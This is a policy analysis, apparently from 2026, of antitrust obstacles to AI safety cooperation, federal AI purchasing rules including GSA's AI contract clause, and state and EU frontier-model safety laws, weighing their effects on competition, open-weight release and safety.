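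Customers have already sued over an alleged pause. On 12 September Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX's AI business, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals, as did Altman. Six days later four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action in California against the four companies. They argue that a slower pace would make their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

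The complaint's main weakness may be its evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to give facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors can behave alike without one. The executives did more than behave alike when they endorsed the same idea on the same day, but that falls short of promising to stop a particular training run. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

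### Guidance from the enforcers

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reduce the uncertainty by explaining what they would not challenge. Their general guidelines from 2000 did this for collaborations whose participants had no more than 20% of the market, unless the agreement was of a kind that courts condemn outright. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and offered no replacement.

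In February 2026, the US antitrust agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked them to restore the 20% market-share limit and set a higher limit of 25% for joint research, as the European Union does. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost certainly have a combined share of more than 25% of the market for frontier models, so neither limit would cover an agreement among all three. To help these companies, the guidelines would have to describe conduct that is permitted whatever the companies' size, such as reporting a fault.

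The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and by 4 August they had issued nothing on AI security. In November the Chamber, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection to slow down together. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One member objected to any guidance that would let officials accept less competition in exchange for safety. This expert thought *Professional Engineers* might forbid this, and that officials who allowed it would soon have to consider other social goals.

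Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The answer often takes months, which is too slow if engineers have just found a dangerous fault. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue, whatever the agencies say.

Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress passed a law that protected this sharing.

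### A safe harbour and the July 2026 bill

A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct if it meets stated conditions. The United States has a partial one for joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and the Act can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could help with joint testing but not with a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to permit pauses that demonstrably reduce risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

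On 23 July 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect companies that cooperate to address six kinds of risk: theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious damage to critical infrastructure; AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down; AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers; and weak protection against intruders.

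| Agreement | What the companies share or give up | Likely treatment now | Treatment under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting faults | Information | Weighed for its effects | Protected if the fault bears on a listed risk |
| Testing unreleased models | Evaluation access | Weighed for its effects, with more care | Protected if the tests concern a listed risk |
| Halting training | Freedom to develop and sell | Possibly condemned outright | Protected after written notice to the Justice Department |

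The list leaves out many ordinary faults, so two companies would usually get no protection for comparing how often their models flatter users, invent facts or discriminate against job applicants. The bill would therefore not have covered much of the 2025 exercise, which included tests for flattery and invented facts. It also would not protect anyone from European competition law, which has its own ban on anticompetitive agreements.

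A company that relied on the bill would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part of its conduct serving other ends. That test is reasonable for an engineer who reports a fault, but much harder to meet for a pause, which is where companies most need reassurance. A pause lets the market leader keep its lead and saves every participant the cost of training. Plaintiffs would call those substantial commercial purposes, so the bill may reassure companies least about pauses.

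The bill's safeguards against abuse are also weaker for pauses. It expressly bars price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, but only under the clause on information and assistance. If one company agreed to stay out of biology and another out of cybersecurity, they could present this as a limit on deployment, and a court would have to decide whether safety was the only purpose.

Companies would need to notify the Justice Department before a pause, but they wouldn't need its approval, and the notice would stay secret. The bill sets no maximum length for a pause. If the companies proved their good faith and purpose, the department could stop the pause only by showing that the pause would probably increase the listed risks overall, and harm to customers, however large, would not be enough. Felstead, by contrast, recommends a transparent, time-limited process.

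The bill could also affect open-weight models. Just Security suggests that American companies might agree to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, since Chinese developers could otherwise distil any model released to the public. That might lengthen the lead that gives defenders time to prepare. It would also make ordinary customers wait longer and delay cheaper models that compete with the participants' own.

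By late July the bill had been introduced but had not advanced, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might create.

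### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Many politicians and officials distrust the companies' request for an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented when the agencies withdrew the old guidelines, but in September he called for deep suspicion of companies that sought exemptions while also lobbying for regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The administration has since compared the request to digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

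Companies have abused safety cooperation before. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They paid for new members to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct.

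BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, and agreed there not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, but Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies could likewise agree on a testing standard and then promise, openly or not, that none of them would exceed it, which would prevent customers from choosing a more careful supplier.

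An article in Just Security replies that the bill's conditions make abuse highly unlikely. People who developed an earlier version of the proposal wrote the article, and their institute advised the bill's sponsors. Their reply is convincing on information sharing, because the bill forbids exchanging prices and companies must control how they use what they learn. It is less convincing on pauses, given the secrecy and the lack of a time limit. Congress could fix both problems and keep the proposal, for example by requiring that the notices be published with dangerous details removed and that each pause end after 90 days unless an independent body renews it.

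Competition from outsiders would limit how much a cartel could harm customers, but it would also weaken a pause. If four American companies stopped training, dissatisfied customers could switch to Moonshot and Z.AI, which would make the pause hard to exploit, but those developers could also continue the dangerous work. A pause that included every capable developer would do much more for safety, but it would leave customers with no alternative, so the companies would need more supervision.

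### Does existing law already allow enough?

Several of the Chamber's experts thought existing law could separate useful cooperation from collusion, and one suggested that companies set safety standards through an ordinary standards body. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Companies carried out the 2025 exercise and formed the Frontier Model Forum without an antitrust exemption, which supports this view.

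Supporters of an exemption answer that companies avoid even lawful cooperation when they fear a lawsuit. A company may expect to win under the rule of reason and still not want to spend years in court. The class action strengthens this argument because it followed within a week of some public statements. The forum's caution about distillation is also good evidence. Its members would profit from stopping it, so lack of interest is unlikely to explain why they hadn't discussed countermeasures.

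The evidence is weaker for safety work that costs companies money or reveals their plans. Companies that cite antitrust law as an obstacle may also have their own reasons for not cooperating, and Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries play a part. Clear guidance would help test the companies' explanation. If the agencies announced that they would not challenge reports of dangerous faults or carefully separated tests of unreleased models, and companies still did little of either, antitrust law would probably not have been the main obstacle.

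Guidance would give a pause less protection, since private plaintiffs could still ask a court to rule the pause illegal. A law requiring every developer to pause would avoid this problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. Amodei has since turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that a state government could authorise safety coordination without waiting for Congress. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has held that federal antitrust law doesn't stop states from replacing competition with regulation. When private companies carry out the policy, the state must set it out clearly and actively supervise the companies. If California allowed AI companies to agree to a pause, its officials would have to review the terms and be able to reject them, whereas under the Senate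 bill the companies would only have to send a notice.

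## Federal AI purchasing rules in the United States

A government can influence AI companies that want to sell to it by writing conditions into its contracts, without a new law or an antitrust exemption. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Federal purchasing rules affect all four kinds of openness. A single clause can help an agency change supplier and let it test a product, but also exclude foreign models and keep the agency's data from the vendor.

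### Two White House memoranda

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 on how agencies should buy AI. One of its main aims is a competitive market, so it tries to prevent vendor lock-in, in which a customer stays with a supplier despite a competitor's better deal because switching would cost too much.

Suppose a competitor offers an agency an equally good service for $1.5 million a year. Switching would cost $1.2 million, because staff would have to rebuild connections to other software, rewrite prompts and repeat tests. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier could charge up to $1.9 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving. If portable data and standard interfaces halved the switching cost, that price limit would fall to $1.7 million a year.

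M-25-22 directs agencies to encourage bids that offer portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices. Their contracts must address lock-in, intellectual property and government data, and vendors can't train commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency agrees. The memorandum encourages testing before an agency awards a contract but doesn't require it. It also favours American products, so it promotes competition among American companies more than entry by foreign ones.

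Discounts can work against these aims. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, reached a 27-month agreement with OpenAI for cheaper access to ChatGPT models (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). If agencies build their work around ChatGPT before the discount expires, they will have less bargaining power over the next price. GSA reduces this danger by making agreements with several suppliers, as it did in August 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

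The second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements an executive order against "ideological biases" in the models that agencies buy. It sets out two "unbiased AI principles" for language models, truthfulness on factual questions and ideological neutrality, and directs agencies to obtain documents from vendors on how their models meet these principles. The memorandum makes an exception for open models available under a free licence, which is practical because an agency that downloads such a model may have no vendor to ask for documents or a promise of neutrality. But the agency may know less about that model than about one it bought, unless it runs its own tests.

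### The first draft of GSA's clause

In early 2026 GSA circulated the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, which would put these policies into contracts. The draft followed a dispute between the government and Anthropic. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the president and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and GSA removed the company from its contract programmes.

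The strictest rule in GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have limited contractors to American AI systems with no components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. It would have closed the federal market to foreign companies, even those from allied countries, and prevented American companies from using foreign open weights in their federal work. A start-up in Ohio that had fine-tuned a French model could not have sold it to an agency, even if it ran the model on American servers.

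Some provisions would restrict vendors' access to government data. The government would own everything officials typed into a system and everything it produced, and vendors could not use this material to train models or guide their marketing. They would have to keep it separate from other customers' data, record any human access and delete it when the contract ended. These limits would protect citizens' records. They would also help competition, because the current supplier couldn't use years of government work to improve its product before the next tender. Other provisions would make the market more open by requiring standard data formats and interfaces, and tools that let agencies export their records.

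The disclosure requirements would give the government some access for evaluating AI systems. Contractors would have to name every AI system they used and say whether anyone had altered it to comply with foreign or commercial rules. On request, they would also have to provide documents on how the system reached decisions, how they had tested it and what biases they knew about. The government would generally keep these documents confidential, so competitors and outside researchers would usually not see them.

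GSA also reserved the right to run automated tests at any time on the product officials were using. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chose, and contractors would have to provide the tools to run them. GSA could keep its own methods secret.

The main contractor would be responsible for its suppliers' compliance with all these terms. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* pointed out that this could apply even if the contractor used an AI system in its work but didn't sell one. CGP (2026), an association of federal contractors, warned in April that applying the clause so broadly would reduce the number of willing vendors and raise prices. Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies. If the legal work cost $200,000, it would add 20% to the cost of a $1 million contract but only 0.2% to that of a $100 million one.

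Another provision affected safety more directly. It would give the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose and bar the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights. A model could therefore keep the refusals it had learned in training, but a vendor might have had to switch off separate filters, such as the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Claude Fable. That would have removed much of the control that structured access gives a provider.

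Supporters of this provision could make a serious argument that an elected government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, and that a company shouldn't be able to overrule it. But a vendor's filters also catch mistakes and misuse by individual employees, so an agency that lost them would need its own.

### The revised draft and the final clause

GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June and accepted comments until 3 August. It announced the final clause on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.

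| Provision | Kind of openness | First draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Market and weights | American systems only | Use American models as much as possible | Foreign-control terms remain, with relief for some open models |
| Government data | Data | Government owns it; no training on it | Same, but contractors keep their existing data | Also covers records that reveal how the government works |
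| Disclosure | Evaluation | Documents on request | No need to disclose weights, source code or trade secrets | Documents on testing for bias still due on request |
| Government testing | Evaluation | Automated tests at any time, with secret methods | Government must explain itself before ending a contract over bias | Tests remain; government can suspend use at any time |
| Terms for suppliers | Market | Contractor responsible for every provider | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms apply to suppliers that handle government data |

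Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, if they created no security risk or risk of foreign control. The draft also limited the government's licence to the work in the contract and the features the vendor sold commercially. This gave vendors a much better argument for keeping their usual safeguards.

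The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies, found two unintended effects in the June draft. The draft's definition of a model's developer included anyone who tested the model, so outside security researchers might have taken on the developer's duties, which could have discouraged independent testing that makes products safer. The draft also exempted models inside "common commercial products". This might have exempted ChatGPT, because so many people use it, but not a small company's specialised medical model. GSA has since largely fixed both problems by removing the definition of a developer and expressly including AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

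The final clause also mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have models prioritise accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. But officials can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Officials could use such a vague test to shut a vendor out of the market because they disliked its politics. The test would also be poor evidence about safety, because a bad result might reflect the examiner's opinions more than a fault in the model.

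GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or adopts a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of approved vendors on 6 November. The clause must still go through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, but in October GSA had not set any dates.

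### Developers who publish weights but host nothing

The June draft had separate terms for companies that develop a model, run it, adapt it or deliver the finished product. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that these terms could apply to companies with no direct government contract. A company counted as a developer if it published an open-weight model.

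Suppose a contractor downloads an open-weight model and builds a tool on it for an agency. The developer released the model under a standard licence that disclaims responsibility, has no agreement with the contractor and never sees the agency's data. It therefore can't report a break-in on the contractor's servers or delete the agency's records. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called such duties unworkable. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that small developers might stop publishing models, which would leave agencies more dependent on a few large closed ones. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

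Contractors have a similar problem with closed models. In its August comments, CGP pointed out that most contractors don't run the models they sell and can't guarantee the models' neutrality or stop the provider's staff from reading content.

The industry's objection holds for duties that only a service's operator can perform. It is weaker when the government wants to know who controls the developer or what data it used, since the developer knows this whether or not it hosts the model. The government has good reasons to ask, because a foreign state could order a company to hand over data or could influence how it trains a model. In June GSA also asked commenters whether the draft did enough to address changes to a model that could covertly affect government data or decisions.

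The final clause separates these concerns fairly well. Its terms apply only to subcontractors that handle government data, so they don't cover a developer that just publishes weights. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA treats foreign control differently depending on how much a developer has published. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause defines three terms:

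- A **fully open model** has its architecture, weights, code and datasets available for public inspection.
- An **open-weight model** has public weights, but its training code and data are not public.
- An **open-LLM component** is a part of a language model that is free and open-source software.

Contractors don't have to pass on the foreign-control terms for fully open models or open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. GSA therefore treats published training data, but not published weights alone, as a reason to worry less about a model's origin.

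The distinction is sensible because outsiders who have the data and code can look for suspicious material and, if they can afford it, retrain the model to see whether it behaves similarly. They could still miss a backdoor, because there is far too much data for people to read. The exception will also cover few leading models. None of the ten that Nobel and colleagues surveyed would have qualified.

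It is less clear how contractors should apply the foreign-control terms to an open-weight model whose developer isn't a subcontractor. They may have to rely on public information about the developer's owners and location, from which they can learn little about what happened during training.

### Hosted American model or downloaded foreign one?

Suppose an agency wants AI to summarise appeals against its benefits decisions. It can buy a hosted American model through a GSA agreement, or download a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and have its own staff run it on isolated servers.

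| | Hosted American model | Downloaded foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Switching supplier | Fair. The agency can negotiate for exports and standard interfaces, but the provider can raise its price or retire the model. | Good. Nobody can withdraw the agency's copy, and other companies can host the same model. |
| Inspection | Weak. The agency can read confidential documents but probably can't see the weights. | Fair. The agency has the weights, but no training data and only the documents that the developer publishes. |
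| Testing | Fair. The agency can test the live product, but has to repeat its tests when the provider changes the model. | Good, if the agency has experts. It can run any test it can afford on a version that stays the same. |
| Control of data | Fair. The agency depends on the provider's promises and security. | Good, if the agency's own servers are secure. |

Switching to a different model would still be expensive in both cases. The hosted model also has advantages not shown in the table. The agency does not need its own cluster of expensive chips, the provider can repair faults, and the agency can hold the provider responsible under the contract.

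The downloaded model does better on all four measures, but the agency could still reasonably reject it. Its developer might have trained it to treat some people differently, for example by leaving out the strongest points in appeals from critics of the Chinese government. Even with the weights and thousands of tests, the agency might miss this unless it happened to test that kind of appeal.

GSA's question about covert changes applies more strongly to the hosted model, because a provider, or someone who had broken into its systems, could alter the model while the agency was using it. The final clause requires contractors to report within seven days any changes that materially weaken safeguards or performance, but this works only if the contractor notices the changes and is honest about them. Nobody can alter the downloaded copy from outside if the servers are properly isolated, so the main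 danger is whatever the developer put in the model before publishing it.

GSA's clause binds companies through contracts, so it would not apply if the agency's staff downloaded free weights. If the agency paid a company to run Kimi K3 for it, the clause would apply, and Chinese control of the developer would probably be a serious obstacle. Separate orders, such as the one that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies, can restrict a model even when the agency runs it itself.

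An American open-weight model running on the agency's own servers would score about the same as Kimi K3, with less risk of foreign influence. The agency would still need chips and experts, and might have to accept a less capable model.

### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions: four at the Department of Defense, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. Its auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials who worked on them. They chose the cases for variety, so the results don't show how common each problem is across the government. The contracts also came before M-25-22, so the review can't show whether the memorandum has worked.

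Officials running Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency struggled to decide, before signing a contract, what rights to data and intellectual property they needed to keep future purchases competitive. They spent two days on the problem with lawyers and contracting staff, and still wanted more training. An agency that secures too few rights may later find that only the original supplier can continue the work.

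Missing rights also limited how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could use its model for assessing disaster damage. FEMA could not share the model's results with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary rights when it awarded the contract.

Testing was another common difficulty. A second FEMA project, which helps communities plan for disasters, used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the terms officials could add, so they couldn't require the vendor to test its planning features after the award. GSA's clause may help here, because it puts a right to test into contracts that agencies can use quickly. But the clause lets the government run tests itself and doesn't require the vendor to run them, so FEMA would still need people who could design the tests and interpret the results.

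Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, reported limited access to technical experts. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to support benefits decisions struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor. GAO also found that the four agencies it reviewed in detail weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. It recommended that each agency require its officials to do so, and all four agreed.

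### Does a competitive tender help a buyer judge safety?

More bidders give an agency more choice, but they help it judge safety only if it can detect how their products differ in safety. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that GSA signed the contract in October 2026 under OneGov, its programme for government-wide deals. The Maryland company will offer agencies discounts until September 2028. Agencies have gained another supplier, but the contract alone doesn't show whether its product is safer than ChatGPT.

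Competition can make products less safe when buyers can't tell how safe they are. Suppose five companies bid for a contract, and thorough safety testing would cost each of them $300,000. If the agency can't tell which companies have done the testing, one that skips it can bid $300,000 less and win on price. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will do this. If the agency tests every product itself and rejects the unsafe ones, careful companies have a better chance of winning and skipping the testing is less profitable.

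Having several bidders also gives the agency more power to demand access. A sole supplier can refuse to let officials test a version without safeguards, but one of five bidders risks losing the sale if it refuses. But the agency has to ask before it chooses a winner, because it loses much of that power afterwards. GSA's clause mainly gives officials the right to test a product they have already bought. Agencies that want to test rival products before the award still rely on M-25-22, which encourages such testing.

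Agencies also have limited time for testing. An agency with 20 days of expert time can test two products for ten days each or ten products for two days each. It will usually do better to eliminate most bidders with short tests and study the remaining two or three closely. A large field makes the agency more likely to find a good product, but adds little to what it can learn about the finalists.

Agencies could get more from each test by sharing the results. The Office of Management and Budget wants them to exchange knowledge about AI purchases through an online repository that GSA runs, but all four agencies in GAO's detailed review said they weren't prepared to do so. Some secrecy towards vendors is reasonable, since a company that knows the exact questions can train its model to answer them. The Association for Competitive Technology accepts this, but wants the government to describe its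 tests in general terms when it signs a contract and not change that description later. A vendor could then prepare for a test of invented legal citations, for example, without seeing the cases officials planned to use.

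## Safety laws as barriers to entry or to release

A company that dislikes the government's purchasing conditions can look for other customers, but it can't avoid a safety law so easily. A safety law can burden start-ups without restricting open-source AI, or the reverse, though opponents often say that such laws would crush both, as if the two faced the same problem. An annual fee of $5 million would ruin many start-ups, but it wouldn't stop Meta from publishing weights. Meta would have to stop if the law required it to switch off every copy of a dangerous model, a duty that a start-up hosting its own closed model could meet cheaply.

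### Compliance costs and small developers

As with government contracts, many of the costs of complying with a safety law barely depend on a company's size. Whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, it needs lawyers to read the law, staff to write a risk assessment and experts to test the model. Suppose this work costs $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
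|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $100 million | 5% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% |

If complying with a safety law costs every company $5 million a year, the smallest might give up, while the largest would hardly notice. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting companies below a certain revenue. If the exemption ends at $100 million, a company that has just outgrown it pays 5% of its revenue. If it ends at $500 million, the company pays 1%, which is unlikely to stop it from growing. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators drafting SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, added a $100 million threshold to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million.

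Lawmakers can also base a threshold on the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). If, for illustration, a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, 10²⁶ about $140 million and 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. Raising the exponent by one therefore makes the threshold ten times as expensive to reach. Computation also gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold gradually applies to smaller companies.

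Revenue thresholds can miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a dangerous model before it sells much. Moonshot, for example, was below a $500 million threshold when it was about to release Kimi K3. An exemption that protects small challengers can therefore cover the developer of one of the world's most capable models.

### Duties that assume control after release

Some duties are impossible to meet at any price once the weights are public, such as monitoring every user or correcting every copy.

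The best-known example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Nobel and colleagues write that it would have imposed obligations after release that open-weight frontier models could not meet. That was clearly true of an early version, which required developers to be able to shut down every copy. Legislators then limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control.

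The final bill would still have made publishing model weights risky for developers. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. This duty would have covered versions that other people had modified at little cost. A developer could have met it by showing that the model lacked dangerous abilities even after further training, but could hardly have met it with safeguards that anyone could remove. The bill would therefore have allowed the open release of harmless models, but might have forced developers to keep dangerous ones on their own servers.

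Supporters of the bill could reasonably say that its purpose is to prevent developers from publishing a model's weights. If publishing the weights creates the danger, a rule that prevents it is working as it should. But lawmakers who intend this should say so and define the dangerous abilities, rather than leave developers to discover that they can't comply.

SB 1047 largely spared small companies, because it covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Newsom objected to this focus on the largest models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The bill shows that a law can threaten open releases without doing much to keep start-ups out of the market.

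Lawmakers can often pursue the same aim through a duty that a publisher of weights can meet:

| Aim | Duty that requires control after release | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Monitor every user | Test before release whether safeguards survive further training |
| Repair faults | Update every copy | Publish a correction and warn known hosts |
| Stop a dangerous model | Shut down every copy | Withhold the weights until the model passes its tests |
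| Learn about incidents | Keep records of all use | Report incidents the developer discovers |

The alternatives protect people less once something has gone wrong. They work best with demanding tests before release, since the developer will have little chance to correct a mistake afterward.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California tried again with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. According to National Law Review, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it has a separate category for those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large group from avoiding that category by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

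Developers below the revenue threshold still have duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up that can spend $140 million on computation can afford to write a short report, so SB 53 is a very low barrier to entry.

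The law is also a low barrier to releasing weights. Developers must publish the report when they deploy a model, and deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. A company can therefore publish the weights and the report together. The law's rules on securing weights apply only to unreleased ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but they don't have to monitor how others use a downloaded model.

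The same leniency limits how much SB 53 protects the public. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes that the law doesn't expressly prohibit releasing models with catastrophic risks, and calls its maximum fine of $1 million per violation "hardly a major disincentive". Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly.

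New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked some open releases, as SB 1047 might have. Later amendments replaced this with disclosure rules close to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Developers that release weights can comply, but they will hear about fewer incidents than companies that host their own models, so New York may learn less about open models than about closed ones.

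Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit adds a fixed cost, but mainly for companies that can afford it. It needn't prevent anyone from publishing weights, because an auditor doesn't have to control copies of a model to check how the developer tested it and whether the developer followed its own framework.

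### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes lighter duties for some open models, whoever developed them. To qualify under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must release it under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but doesn't have to publish the training data.

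Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence is not "free and open-source" if it limits a model to research or requires large users to get separate permission. Llama's licence would not qualify because it has a special condition for very large companies.

A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or separate documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. It still has to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act's preamble gives a good reason for keeping these two duties: an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data.

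Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An open licence doesn't make a dangerous ability less dangerous, so it would be a poor reason to waive these duties. The preamble says that developers may find it harder to take the necessary measures after an open release, and that regulators therefore need early notice.

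Some of these duties still fit hosted models better. According to CMS, the Commission's voluntary code of practice lets signatories put a model on the market only if its systemic risk is acceptable and will remain so. The developer of a hosted model can keep checking this and withdraw the model if the risk grows, but a publisher of weights has to predict what other people will do with the model over many years. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open models, and encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model. The code therefore doesn't require publishers of weights to control every copy.

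The exemption is a poor way to help small developers. If Google releases a modest model under Apache 2.0, it is exempt from the documentation duties. A ten-person company in Lyon that sells a similar closed model has to prepare both sets of documents, although the Act's preamble calls for simplified compliance for small companies. A revenue threshold would give the relief to the company that needs it.

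Published weights also don't fully replace documentation. Regulators would otherwise receive documents describing how the developer trained and tested the model and where the data came from, which nobody can reliably work out from the weights. The Commission can still request information if it investigates, but it may have to start without prepared documentation. Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for treating openness too simply. A better exemption would waive each document only if the developer had published the same information. The US General Services Administration's purchasing clause comes closer to this, since public weights alone don't qualify a model for its open-model exception.

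### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei proposed much stronger legislation at the end of November 2026, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that developers would have to assess models when they began training them or using them internally, and that the government could block training runs as well as releases. Amodei would rather slow a developer whose model becomes dangerously capable without matching safeguards than cap its computation. Parekh considers the proposal close to requiring a licence to train models.

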